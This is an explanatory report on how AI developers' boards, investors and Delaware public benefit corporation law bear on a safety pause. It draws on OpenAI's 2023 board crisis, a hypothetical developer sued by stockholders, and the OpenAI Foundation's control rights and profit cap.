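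The $10 billion includes both a share of OpenAI's revenue and payments for cloud services, in unknown proportions, according to Ámbito. The revenue share is reportedly 20%, but neither company has confirmed this. A training pause would not reduce the revenue-share payments, so Microsoft would have little reason to oppose it. Withdrawing a widely used model would reduce those payments and disrupt Microsoft's own products, giving Microsoft a much stronger reason to keep serving the model.

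## Investor pressure in OpenAI's 2023 board crisis

A partner that funds a developer, supplies its computing and licenses its technology can put pressure on it without any right to give it orders. Microsoft was in that position in November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had left the board. The board was not trying to pause AI development, but the episode shows that a frontier developer's board can vote for a decision and be unable to uphold it.

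### What the board could do on its own

OpenAI raised money through a for-profit subsidiary, but the directors of its nonprofit parent controlled the subsidiary and owed investors no financial duty. Tasha McCauley, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later testified that she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Elon Musk's lawyers, testified that such a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

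Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no board seat. A 2019 memo described by GeekWire gave it approval rights over changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to investors, and any merger or dissolution. GeekWire does not list a right to approve the choice of chief executive.

Investors already influenced OpenAI's goals before the crisis. In 2022, the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, who later became its chief technology officer. Altman had told staff they needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment.

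Much of this evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk's side selected many of the exhibits, so the published messages may exaggerate Microsoft's influence. Fortune (2026) reported that on 18 May an advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits. The jury did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

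### The sequence by day

The table combines press reports from the time with the trial record, including messages described in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Days are in Pacific time.

| Day | The board | Microsoft, investors and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 16 November | Helen Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever sign Altman's dismissal and tell Murati she will be interim chief executive | |
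| Friday, 17 November | Dismisses Altman at noon and removes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board | Murati warns Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman hears; Brockman and several researchers resign |
| Saturday, 18 November | Reportedly discusses Altman's return | Investors press for his return; Microsoft prepares a subsidiary for him |
| Sunday, 19 November | Stands by its decision and appoints Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video site Twitch, in place of Murati | Microsoft announces that night that it will hire Altman and Brockman |
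| Monday, 20 November | Sutskever changes sides | Almost all staff threaten to leave for Microsoft |
| Tuesday, 21 November | Agrees to Altman's return and a new board | Altman discusses candidates for the board with Microsoft's executives |
| Wednesday, 22 November | | Investors and staff adjust to the settlement, announced late the previous night |

The new board consisted of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman agreed to an investigation and initially stayed off the board.

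The old directors kept their legal power until they gave it up. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three could have outvoted him and kept Shear. But if nearly all the employees had left, little of the company would have remained for Shear to run.

### Microsoft's offer to hire the staff

On Saturday evening, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reported that the company had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them on Monday morning. Chief executive Satya Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that taking on OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion. That was nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI, and about $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees.

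The estimate included the value of employees' unvested shares. Employees normally lose these shares if they leave, which gives them a strong reason to stay through a crisis. Microsoft could remove that reason by offering to replace the shares.

Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead "a new advanced AI research team" (Fortune, 2023). Toner testified that Microsoft also offered jobs to other OpenAI employees (Local News Matters, 2026).

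At the trial, Nadella denied pressuring the board to restore Altman, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. He acknowledged helping Altman return, according to Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. In his deposition, he called the hiring plan "definitely not my preferred thing" and said the worst outcome would have been staff joining competitors. He may well have meant the offer as a precaution, but it weakened the board's position because the directors now risked losing the whole company to its largest investor.

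The revolt began before Microsoft's offer. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had already told Altman and Brockman they would resign. The offer made it much less risky for them to carry out the threat.

### Compute, licenses and the new board

The published accounts of the exhibits contain no threat by Microsoft to cut off OpenAI's computing power. Musk's lawyers had strong reason to present such a threat if they had found one, so this is fairly good evidence that Microsoft did not make one in writing, though it could have made one by phone. The directors would also have known, without being told, how much OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computers.

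Threatening OpenAI would have been awkward for Microsoft because its own products relied on OpenAI's models. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI", and in his announcement on Sunday he promised to continue the partnership. Microsoft's compute and licenses probably mattered more because they made its hiring offer credible. Microsoft had the chips for Altman's new team, and its existing rights to OpenAI's technology might have spared the team from starting again.

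Microsoft's approval rights may also have narrowed the board's options. During the weekend the directors reportedly approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a deal that could have led to a merger. He declined, but Microsoft could probably have blocked a merger anyway under the rights described in the 2019 memo.

The best-documented example of Microsoft's influence came on Tuesday, when Altman asked its executives about possible directors. Nadella rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Scott called Greene a "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in 2024.

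Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith considered Summers "too risky", but Altman was willing to accept him, and Summers joined the board. Nadella testified that Altman had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The board was legally free to do so, but Altman asked whether Microsoft could "live with" the proposed board before agreeing to it. Microsoft, a shareholder without a vote, was effectively helping to choose the people who would supervise its investment.

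### The share sale and talk of lawsuits

When the board dismissed Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a *tender offer*, an offer to buy shares from existing holders at a set price. The sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The money would have gone to employees rather than to the company, so canceling the sale would have prevented many employees from selling their shares but would not have reduced OpenAI's cash.

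The Information reported that Altman's removal had put the sale at risk, and later that it would go ahead after his return. Employees therefore had a financial reason to want him back. Bloomberg reported that Thrive was seeking his reinstatement. But neither these reports nor the messages described by GeekWire and Field establish whether employees acted because of the sale. Staff who feared that OpenAI was about to collapse had good reason to object even if they owned no shares.

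Investors' legal threats were weaker. Reuters reported on 20 November that some investors were considering suing the board. They would have struggled to show that the directors had broken a duty to them, because the nonprofit's duty was to its mission. Defending a lawsuit would still have taken the directors' time and money, but there is little evidence that the threat changed their decision.

Investors' lobbying helped bring the directors into talks over the weekend, but it did not secure an agreement, and the directors appointed Shear on Sunday. They gave in only after Microsoft's public offer, the staff letter and Sutskever's change of mind. These came within about a day of one another and were closely connected, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

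### The staff letter

By a contemporary count, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees (about 97%) signed the letter. Field puts the eventual number at more than 750. The signatories threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigned, and complained that the way it had dismissed him had "undermined our mission and company".

An employee's signature was weaker evidence of support for Altman than a resignation, because employees could sign without leaving and refusing became harder as more colleagues signed. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

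Still, the directors could not safely assume the letter's signatories were bluffing. Several senior researchers had already resigned, and Microsoft was ready to hire the rest. If even half the signatories had left, OpenAI would have lost almost half its staff.

Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", according to the messages Field describes. If she was right, Sutskever's reversal is especially informative. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had considered Altman's leadership for about a year before acting. He had also given the board a 52-page memo of complaints. Daily Tribune reports that he changed his mind because he feared the dismissal would destroy the company.

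### Was the dismissal about safety?

The board's first statement said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. On Sunday it added that his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Neither statement said that OpenAI had built a dangerous model or should stop training one.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary published by OpenAI, the firm found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

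Safety plays a larger role in Toner's testimony. She said that Altman had not given OpenAI's board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of the company's products. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the joint board's approval, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without the joint board's review. Altman had told OpenAI's directors that GPT-4 Turbo did not need that review.

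These accounts are compatible if the directors did not consider any particular product too dangerous but no longer trusted Altman to tell them if one was. The review's conclusion carries some weight because, according to OODA Loop (2024), the review also cleared the old board of acting in bad faith. However, the board that commissioned the review took office under the settlement that reinstated Altman. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale distinguished safety concerns from a loss of trust in Altman.

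### Money or a poorly explained decision

Fortune (2023) drew the usual lesson the day after the settlement, writing "Looks like the money won" and predicting that OpenAI would move further from its safety-first roots. Considerable evidence supports this view. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, who also stood to lose money if Thrive's offer fell through, and Altman cleared the new board with Microsoft's executives. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the directors Nadella suggested had a safety background, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem.

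Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the replacement directors lacked the safety experience of those who had left. OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of 2024. That is consistent with Fortune's prediction, but a year had passed and the company was growing quickly, so the board crisis may not have been the main cause.

Others blame the directors for preparing poorly. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected to destabilize the company. Nadella testified that he repeatedly asked what Altman had done and never got a specific answer. According to an email published in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), Microsoft had decided by Sunday morning that the firing happened because Sutskever had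 fallen out with his boss.

The board also needed Murati to defend its decision to staff. Toner testified that Murati had supplied some of the evidence against Altman but would not tell her team so. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati wanted the board to make the dismissal legitimate, while Toner thought Murati's own support would do that.

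A fuller explanation might have kept some staff and delayed Microsoft's offer, but it seems unlikely to have been enough by itself. Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, although they knew the complaints better than almost anyone. Murati told Altman that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons" for his removal. Besides explaining their decision, the directors needed a successor whom staff would follow and a convincing plan for keeping the company together.

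Neither explanation works well without the other. The poorly prepared dismissal turned staff against the board before Microsoft made its offer, and Microsoft's money then made the staff's threat to leave credible. The board might have kept enough staff to survive the offer if it had prepared better, and it might have had time to recover from its mistakes if Microsoft had not made the offer.

### If the board had halted a model

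A board can halt a model without dismissing the chief executive if the chief executive complies. OpenAI's management announced the 2026 halts itself, so staff did not have to choose between Altman and the board. If Altman had opposed a halt, the directors might have had to replace him and would then have faced the same danger as in 2023.

If the directors had acted because of worrying test results, they might have found it easier to explain themselves, because they could have shown staff the results. The complaints about Altman depended on private conversations and on colleagues who did not want to come forward. Test results can also be hard to share. Publishing details of how a model found a way to break into computer systems, for example, could help attackers.

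Staff who agreed with the reason for the halt would still have had money at stake in their shares. Some employees may leave because their company refuses to halt, but the 2023 letter is weak evidence of how many would, because it concerned a choice between Altman and the board rather than between safety and money.

A rival's hiring offer would also do more harm during a halt. Microsoft's offer in 2023 could have drawn away OpenAI's staff, but a similar offer during a halt could also move the dangerous research to a company that had not agreed to stop. Noncompete agreements, which bar departing staff from working for a rival, would help little because California, where OpenAI is based, generally does not enforce them.

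The directors gave Murati less than a day's notice and Microsoft a few minutes'. More notice would have given them time to win support, but also given Altman time to organize against them. A board planning for a possible halt has less need for secrecy. If it sets its stopping rules before training starts, it can share them with staff and the main compute supplier before anyone knows which model will trigger them.

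## Public benefit corporation law

Directors who halt a model may have to defend the decision in court as well as to investors and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware *public benefit corporations* (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, other people's interests and a stated public benefit. This status makes it very hard for stockholders to win a lawsuit over a safety pause, and almost as hard for anyone to win one over a refusal to pause.

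### What directors must balance

Delaware introduced the PBC in August 2013, according to Practical Law (2020), a legal reference service. The rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the state's General Corporation Law, which make up the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*. The rest of Delaware corporate law applies to a PBC except where these sections differ.

A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Section 365 requires directors to balance that benefit with stockholders' "pecuniary interests" and the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. For an AI developer, those people could include customers, staff and anyone a dangerous model might harm. The section does not rank or weight the three interests.

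Directors who make such a decision have met their duties if they were informed and disinterested, and if the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Lawyers call this a *safe harbor*. The last condition is a low bar, because a decision meets it if even one sensible person could have approved it.

Under Section 365, owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A director without a conflict who balances competing interests badly has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. This matters because Delaware lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

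### Who can sue, what the company reports, and how the status ends

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Under section 367, they must own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's 3 December share price, $2 million bought about 16,600 shares, while 2% of the company would have cost $44 billion. OpenAI is unlisted, so its stockholders need 2%, worth $25 billion at its November valuation. Microsoft and SoftBank each own enough to sue alone, but most other investors would have to sue together.

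Section 366 requires the company to give stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, facts about the results and an assessment of success. The board chooses the objectives and standards. The company must publish the statement or obtain outside certification only if its charter or bylaws require it. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, said Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. A year-long halt could begin and end between two statements.

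A PBC can drop its status by amending its charter. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) included special voting rules for such changes, but Delaware removed them in 2020. The default is now the ordinary rule, which requires the board's approval and a majority of the outstanding votes. A charter can set stricter requirements.

A company can also remain a public benefit corporation but change its stated benefit. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic promised in its 2021 charter to develop AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and in later versions replaced this with the long-term benefit of humanity. That change was harmless, but a company could use the same procedure to adopt a purpose that gave directors less reason to pause.

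### The first ruling on PBC directors

No Delaware court had ruled on PBC directors' duties until July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). Few PBCs are publicly listed, and the older ones, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than Anthropic.

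The case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students. According to the law firm Reed Smith, MPower ran short of cash in early 2025, and two of its largest lenders gained control through a financing deal. Stockholders sued the independent directors who had evaluated the deal and accused the lenders of helping those directors breach their duties.

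The main question was whether PBC directors selling control of a company must seek the best price for stockholders, as the Delaware Supreme Court required of directors in *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986). The Court of Chancery, the state's business court, held that they need not, because that duty conflicts with the duty to balance. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the court left open whether courts should examine such sales more closely under a test it called "PBC enhanced scrutiny". Another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2026), reports that the court dismissed the claims because the stockholders had not alleged facts that would defeat the safe harbor.

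This is useful but limited evidence of how a court would treat a pause. The ruling comes from a trial court and concerns the rescue of a small company, not a decision to stop profitable work. Much of the commentary on it comes from law firms that advise boards. Simmerman helped design Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and her firm, Wilson Sonsini, worked on Anthropic's listing.

### A stockholder sues over a pause

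Suppose Alder, the invented developer, is now a listed Delaware PBC with one billion shares trading at $200. Tests suggest that the model it is training can break into well-defended computer systems and hide the evidence. The board halts training for a year. The share price falls to $100, reducing Alder's market value by $100 billion, and a pension fund sues the directors.

*Standing.* The fund owns 30,000 shares, now worth $3 million, which is enough under section 367. It would probably have to bring a *derivative* suit, on Alder's behalf, because its complaint is that the directors damaged the company. Any damages would go to Alder. The fund must have owned shares when the board made its decision. It must also either ask the board to sue or show that too many directors have conflicts of interest for the board to consider the request fairly, and many derivative suits end at this stage.

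The fund has little basis for challenging the directors' disinterest. One of Alder's nine directors owns a large stake in a rival that gained customers during the halt, so she did not vote. The other eight own Alder shares and lost money on the decision.

*Information.* The directors read the test results, heard from an outside evaluator and saw a forecast of the cost. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), by contrast, the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent after they approved a sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without studying the documents. If the danger at Alder had been urgent, the board could have halted training for two weeks to gather information before deciding whether to pause for a full year.

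To show that the directors acted in bad faith, the fund needs evidence of another motive, such as using safety as a pretext to force out the chief executive or to help a friendly bidder buy Alder cheaply. Showing that the directors gave too little weight to stockholders is not enough.

The fund argues that three months would have been long enough. The court would only have to decide whether any person of ordinary, sound judgment could have chosen a year, not whether the fund is right. The directors would have a weaker defense if they had halted training on a rumor, or continued the halt for months after engineers had fixed the problem.

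The court would probably dismiss the case without a trial. Even if the fund won, it would be unlikely to get training restarted, since courts are reluctant to direct a company's research. Anthropic's stockholders would also have had warning. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that, according to the prospectus, the company may delay or abandon opportunities because of its public benefit purpose.

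Based on *Drakes Landing*, the law firm Akerman recommends that a PBC board hire independent advisers, consider alternatives and keep minutes that show how it balanced the competing interests. For Alder, that would mean roughly the following.

| Issue in court | What the board should have on file |
|---|---|
| Disinterest | Each director's financial interests and a note of who did not vote |
| Information | Test results, the outside evaluator's report, objections from engineers and a forecast of the cost |
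| Balancing | Minutes that discuss stockholders, people the model could harm and the public benefit |
| Sound judgment | The alternatives, the reasons for choosing a year and the conditions for restarting sooner |

Such records became more important in March 2025, when Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21. Under the law, stockholders who inspect a company's records can mostly see only formal documents, such as minutes and board papers. Those documents may be nearly all the pension fund can see before it sues. Akerman notes that the stockholders in *Drakes Landing* hurt their case by not obtaining any. Delaware's 2026 amendments to its corporate law did not change the PBC rules, according to Richards Layton's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

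### A stockholder sues over a refusal to pause

Now suppose Alder's board reads the same test results and continues training. The share price rises to $240.

| Who objects | Can they sue over the balancing? | What else they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A stockholder with shares worth $2 million | Yes, but the safe harbor applies | Sue over failed oversight in extreme cases |
| A smaller stockholder | Only together with others | Vote against directors |
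| An employee without shares | No | Resign, or report illegal conduct |
| A customer | No | Enforce its own contract |
| A member of the public | No | Sue if the model injures them |

If the board decides not to pause, the pension fund can bring the same kind of claim against that decision. The directors again only have to show that they were informed and disinterested and that a sensible person could have agreed with them. They might argue that the safeguards were adequate, or that a less careful rival would otherwise reach the same capability first. They could rely on the same kinds of records they would have used to defend a pause.

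Members of the public cannot enforce the purpose, even though it exists for their benefit. Under section 365, directors owe them no duty because of it, and section 367 allows only stockholders to sue. An activist who bought $2 million of Alder shares after the decision could not bring a derivative suit over it. When Anthropic introduced its trust in 2023, it acknowledged that PBC status gave its board "legal latitude" but did not make directors accountable to the public.

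Stockholders have a stronger claim if the directors never looked for the danger. Under cases beginning with *Caremark* (1996), Delaware directors can be liable for bad-faith failures of oversight. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. Directors of ordinary corporations have the same duty, and it doesn't depend on balancing, so the $2 million threshold probably doesn't apply.

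An Alder board that never asked for test results would therefore be more exposed to liability than one that read them, debated them and took the risk. A board that knowingly broke a safety law would also lose its protection. But these suits usually come after the harm, and any damages go to the company rather than to the people it injured.

### Would an ordinary corporation have to keep training?

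Most safety pauses would be legal at an ordinary Delaware corporation too. Under the *business judgment rule*, courts do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by disinterested directors. A board can accept a large short-term loss to avoid lawsuits, new regulation or the loss of customers' trust. In *Paramount v. Time* (1989), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors may follow a long-term plan even when stockholders could make more money immediately.

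The directors need a reason that connects the pause to the company's value. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founder and the chief executive of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, together controlled the company and adopted a plan that limited how many shares eBay, a minority stockholder, could own. They said they were protecting the site's culture of public service. The Court of Chancery struck the plan down because directors of a for-profit corporation could not defend a policy whose stated aim was not to maximize the corporation's economic value for stockholders.

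The two forms differ when a pause is bad for stockholders but good for everyone else. Suppose Alder is worth $200 billion, and its directors think releasing a model carries a 5% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company. The expected loss to stockholders is $10 billion, because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth. The disaster would also cost other people $2 trillion, an expected loss of $100 billion. If a pause would permanently reduce Alder's value by $30 billion, pausing is worthwhile only if the directors count the harm to others.

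An ordinary board that recorded this reasoning would have difficulty defending the pause under *eBay*, while a PBC board could approve it. The ordinary board also couldn't defend the pause by arguing that the disaster would damage other companies in which its stockholders own shares. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), which concerned Meta, the Court of Chancery held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in the particular company. In practice, few boards have estimates this precise, and an ordinary board could often say honestly that it expects a pause to pay off in the long run.

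PBC status would matter more if a long pause forced the developer to sell itself. Suppose one buyer offers $100 a share and plans to restart training at once, while another offers $90 and promises to continue the pause. An ordinary board would normally have to take the $100, but after *Drakes Landing* a PBC board could accept the $90.

In *Air Products v. Airgas* (2011), the Court of Chancery let directors block a bid they considered too low, although many stockholders wanted to accept it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's high offer, even if they had distrusted him. Given *Airgas*, that probably overstates the pressure on an ordinary board that doesn't want to sell.

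### Texas and Nevada

Companies can also choose another state's law. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of the shares, for stockholders who want to bring a derivative suit. For a company worth as much as Anthropic, 3% would be about $66 billion of stock. Nevada lets directors of ordinary corporations consider the interests of employees, customers and society. Those directors pay damages only if their breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law.

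Both states therefore protect directors who pause at least as well as Delaware does, and they give the same protection to directors who don't. Directors have this protection even if the company isn't a benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped that status by May 2024. Its successor, SpaceXAI, belongs to SpaceX, a Texas corporation.

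### Permission without a duty

Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises many large companies, concluded after *Drakes Landing* that PBC directors "can and must balance". Directors can rely on that permission in court, but the duty is hard to enforce, so PBC law permits a pause without requiring one. OpenAI's directors must put the mission before stockholders' financial interests when making safety decisions, but this stricter rule comes from the company's agreements with state officials, not from the PBC statute. Gadinis, in *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

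Legal scholars who study AI developers mostly worry that these companies will protect the public too little. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir argue in a forthcoming article that directors appointed to advance the public interest usually lack stockholders' backing or financial leverage, so their influence is "largely symbolic". Gad Weiss points out in a 2025 working paper that investors who pay in stages, technology partners and indispensable founders can all push a developer to give safety less priority, and none of them needs to win a lawsuit to do so.

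Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that this can happen but also warn of the opposite danger. OpenAI and Anthropic let people whom investors did not choose decide how much profit to sacrifice. Because no one can measure success at benefiting humanity well enough to reward it, these people may sacrifice too much profit as well as too little, and may even damage their own mission.

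Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the company's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted. An AI developer's pause could fail in a similar way if its researchers left for a company that had not paused. Fried and Reiter also argue that unguarded firms would take the opportunities a cautious one gave up.

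The evidence for this theory is thin. It consists of two failures, the second being OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman, which the company's own review found was not about product safety. Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. But he and Reiter are right to focus on who controls the board, because PBC law leaves that to the charter.

Whoever elects a PBC's directors can usually replace them. Anthropic's trust elects most of its board, and OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the directors of its PBC. Alder's stockholders elect its whole board. After the share price halves, an investor who wants training to resume can buy 10% of the votes for $10 billion instead of $20 billion. If the investor persuades enough other stockholders to elect new directors, the new board can restart training the same day, and section 365 will protect that decision too.

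## OpenAI's profit cap, nonprofit control and safety committee

An investor who wanted OpenAI to resume training could not buy enough shares to elect a new board, because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors. Until October 2025, OpenAI also limited how much its investors could earn, but that limit would have done little to protect a pause. The Foundation's control could do much more, but nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

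### The 2019 profit cap

In March 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, created a for-profit partnership to raise billions of dollars for computing. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would receive everything above that (OpenAI, 2019). In TechCrunch's example, an investor who puts in $10 million reaches the cap at $1 billion. The table extends this example to include a pause that cuts the value of the stake by a fifth.

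| Value of the stake without a cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives | Investor's loss from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing | $100 million |
| $1.1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | $120 million |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | Nothing |

An investor whose expected returns are well below the profit cap has as much reason to oppose a pause as any other shareholder. The nonprofit bears the whole loss from a pause if returns would otherwise have been far above the cap.

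A cap also makes gambles less attractive. Suppose an investor's stake would be worth $900 million after a pause, while continuing has a one-in-five chance of making it worth $10 billion and otherwise leaves it worthless. The gamble is worth $2 billion on average without a cap. A $1 billion cap reduces that to $200 million, so the investor should prefer the pause.

But a developer in a long pause needs new money, and new investors are furthest from their caps. OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Even with a cap of ten times the investment, an investor who bought at the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion would not reach it until OpenAI was worth about $1.6 trillion, more than its valuation in November 2026.

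The cap also did not affect who could vote. Other 2019 terms did more to protect a pause. Investors and employees had to agree that OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the company would not license a technology if doing so went against the mission. These terms were not enough to counter the pressure from the staff revolt and Microsoft's hiring offer in 2023.

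OpenAI loosened the cap before removing it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, more than doubling in four years. The October 2025 recapitalization, which investors had made a condition of much of their funding, abolished the cap. Early investors had the most to gain from its removal. Khosla's firm had paid $50 million for about 5% of OpenAI. If later share sales had reduced that to 1%, the stake would be worth $12.5 billion at the November 2026 valuation, but a 100-times cap would have limited it to $5 billion.

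### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

In the recapitalization, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, estimates that the Foundation's share fell to about 22% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, assuming all of that money bought new shares. The Foundation also has rights to further shares, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, on top of $140.2 billion in shares.

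This dilution doesn't weaken the Foundation's control, because the Foundation appoints directors through a separate class of stock, Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives it the "sole" power to appoint directors. The memorandum also gives it the power to remove them, but without the word "sole", so other stockholders may also be able to remove a director, though they could not choose the replacement.

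The Foundation is also one of OpenAI's largest investors. Its 22% stake was worth about $275 billion at November's valuation, so a pause that cut the valuation by a fifth would cost the Foundation about $55 billion. By comparison, it gave away about $41 million in 2025. Its directors owe their duty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but they could reasonably see the stake's value as a means of pursuing that mission.

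### What the attorneys general required

California's memorandum is dated 27 October 2025. The next day, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that she would not object to the recapitalization. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same conditions. These are the ones that matter most for a pause.

| Condition | What it requires | What it leaves open |
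|---|---|---|
| Mission-only rule | On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission | Which decisions count as safety and security issues |
| Power to halt | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow it | Whether it can also halt training |
| Approval right | A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over PBC actions on safety and security | The contract's wording, which OpenAI has not published |
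| Committee chair | The chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can attend every PBC board and committee meeting | The chair has no vote at those meetings |
| Second separate director | Within a year, one more Foundation director must stay off the PBC board | All the others may sit on both boards |
| Notice to California | 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new PBC mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state | Notice does not give the attorney general a veto |

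If OpenAI's directors rejected a halt because it would cost stockholders $20 billion, they would break the rule that they consider only the mission in such decisions. They could still argue that losing $20 billion, or falling behind a less careful rival, would harm the mission. A court would find it hard to tell that argument from an ordinary concern for profit.

The mission-only rule probably doesn't cover many of the decisions that make a pause expensive. Signing a $300 billion compute contract looks like a business decision, so directors can weigh stockholders' interests in making it. By the time they consider a pause under the rule, OpenAI already owes the money. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish its interpretation of "safety and security".

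California's text explicitly includes "halting the release of models or AI systems" but not halting training. The committee may still have the power to halt training, since it oversees both model development and deployment, and its approval right covers the PBC's actions in both areas. But an approval right is most useful when management has to ask before starting something, and it may be less useful for stopping a training run already under way.

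OpenAI must also publish its Charter, which promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, the company will stop competing with that project and help it instead. The promise would not apply if OpenAI were in the lead and found its own model dangerous.

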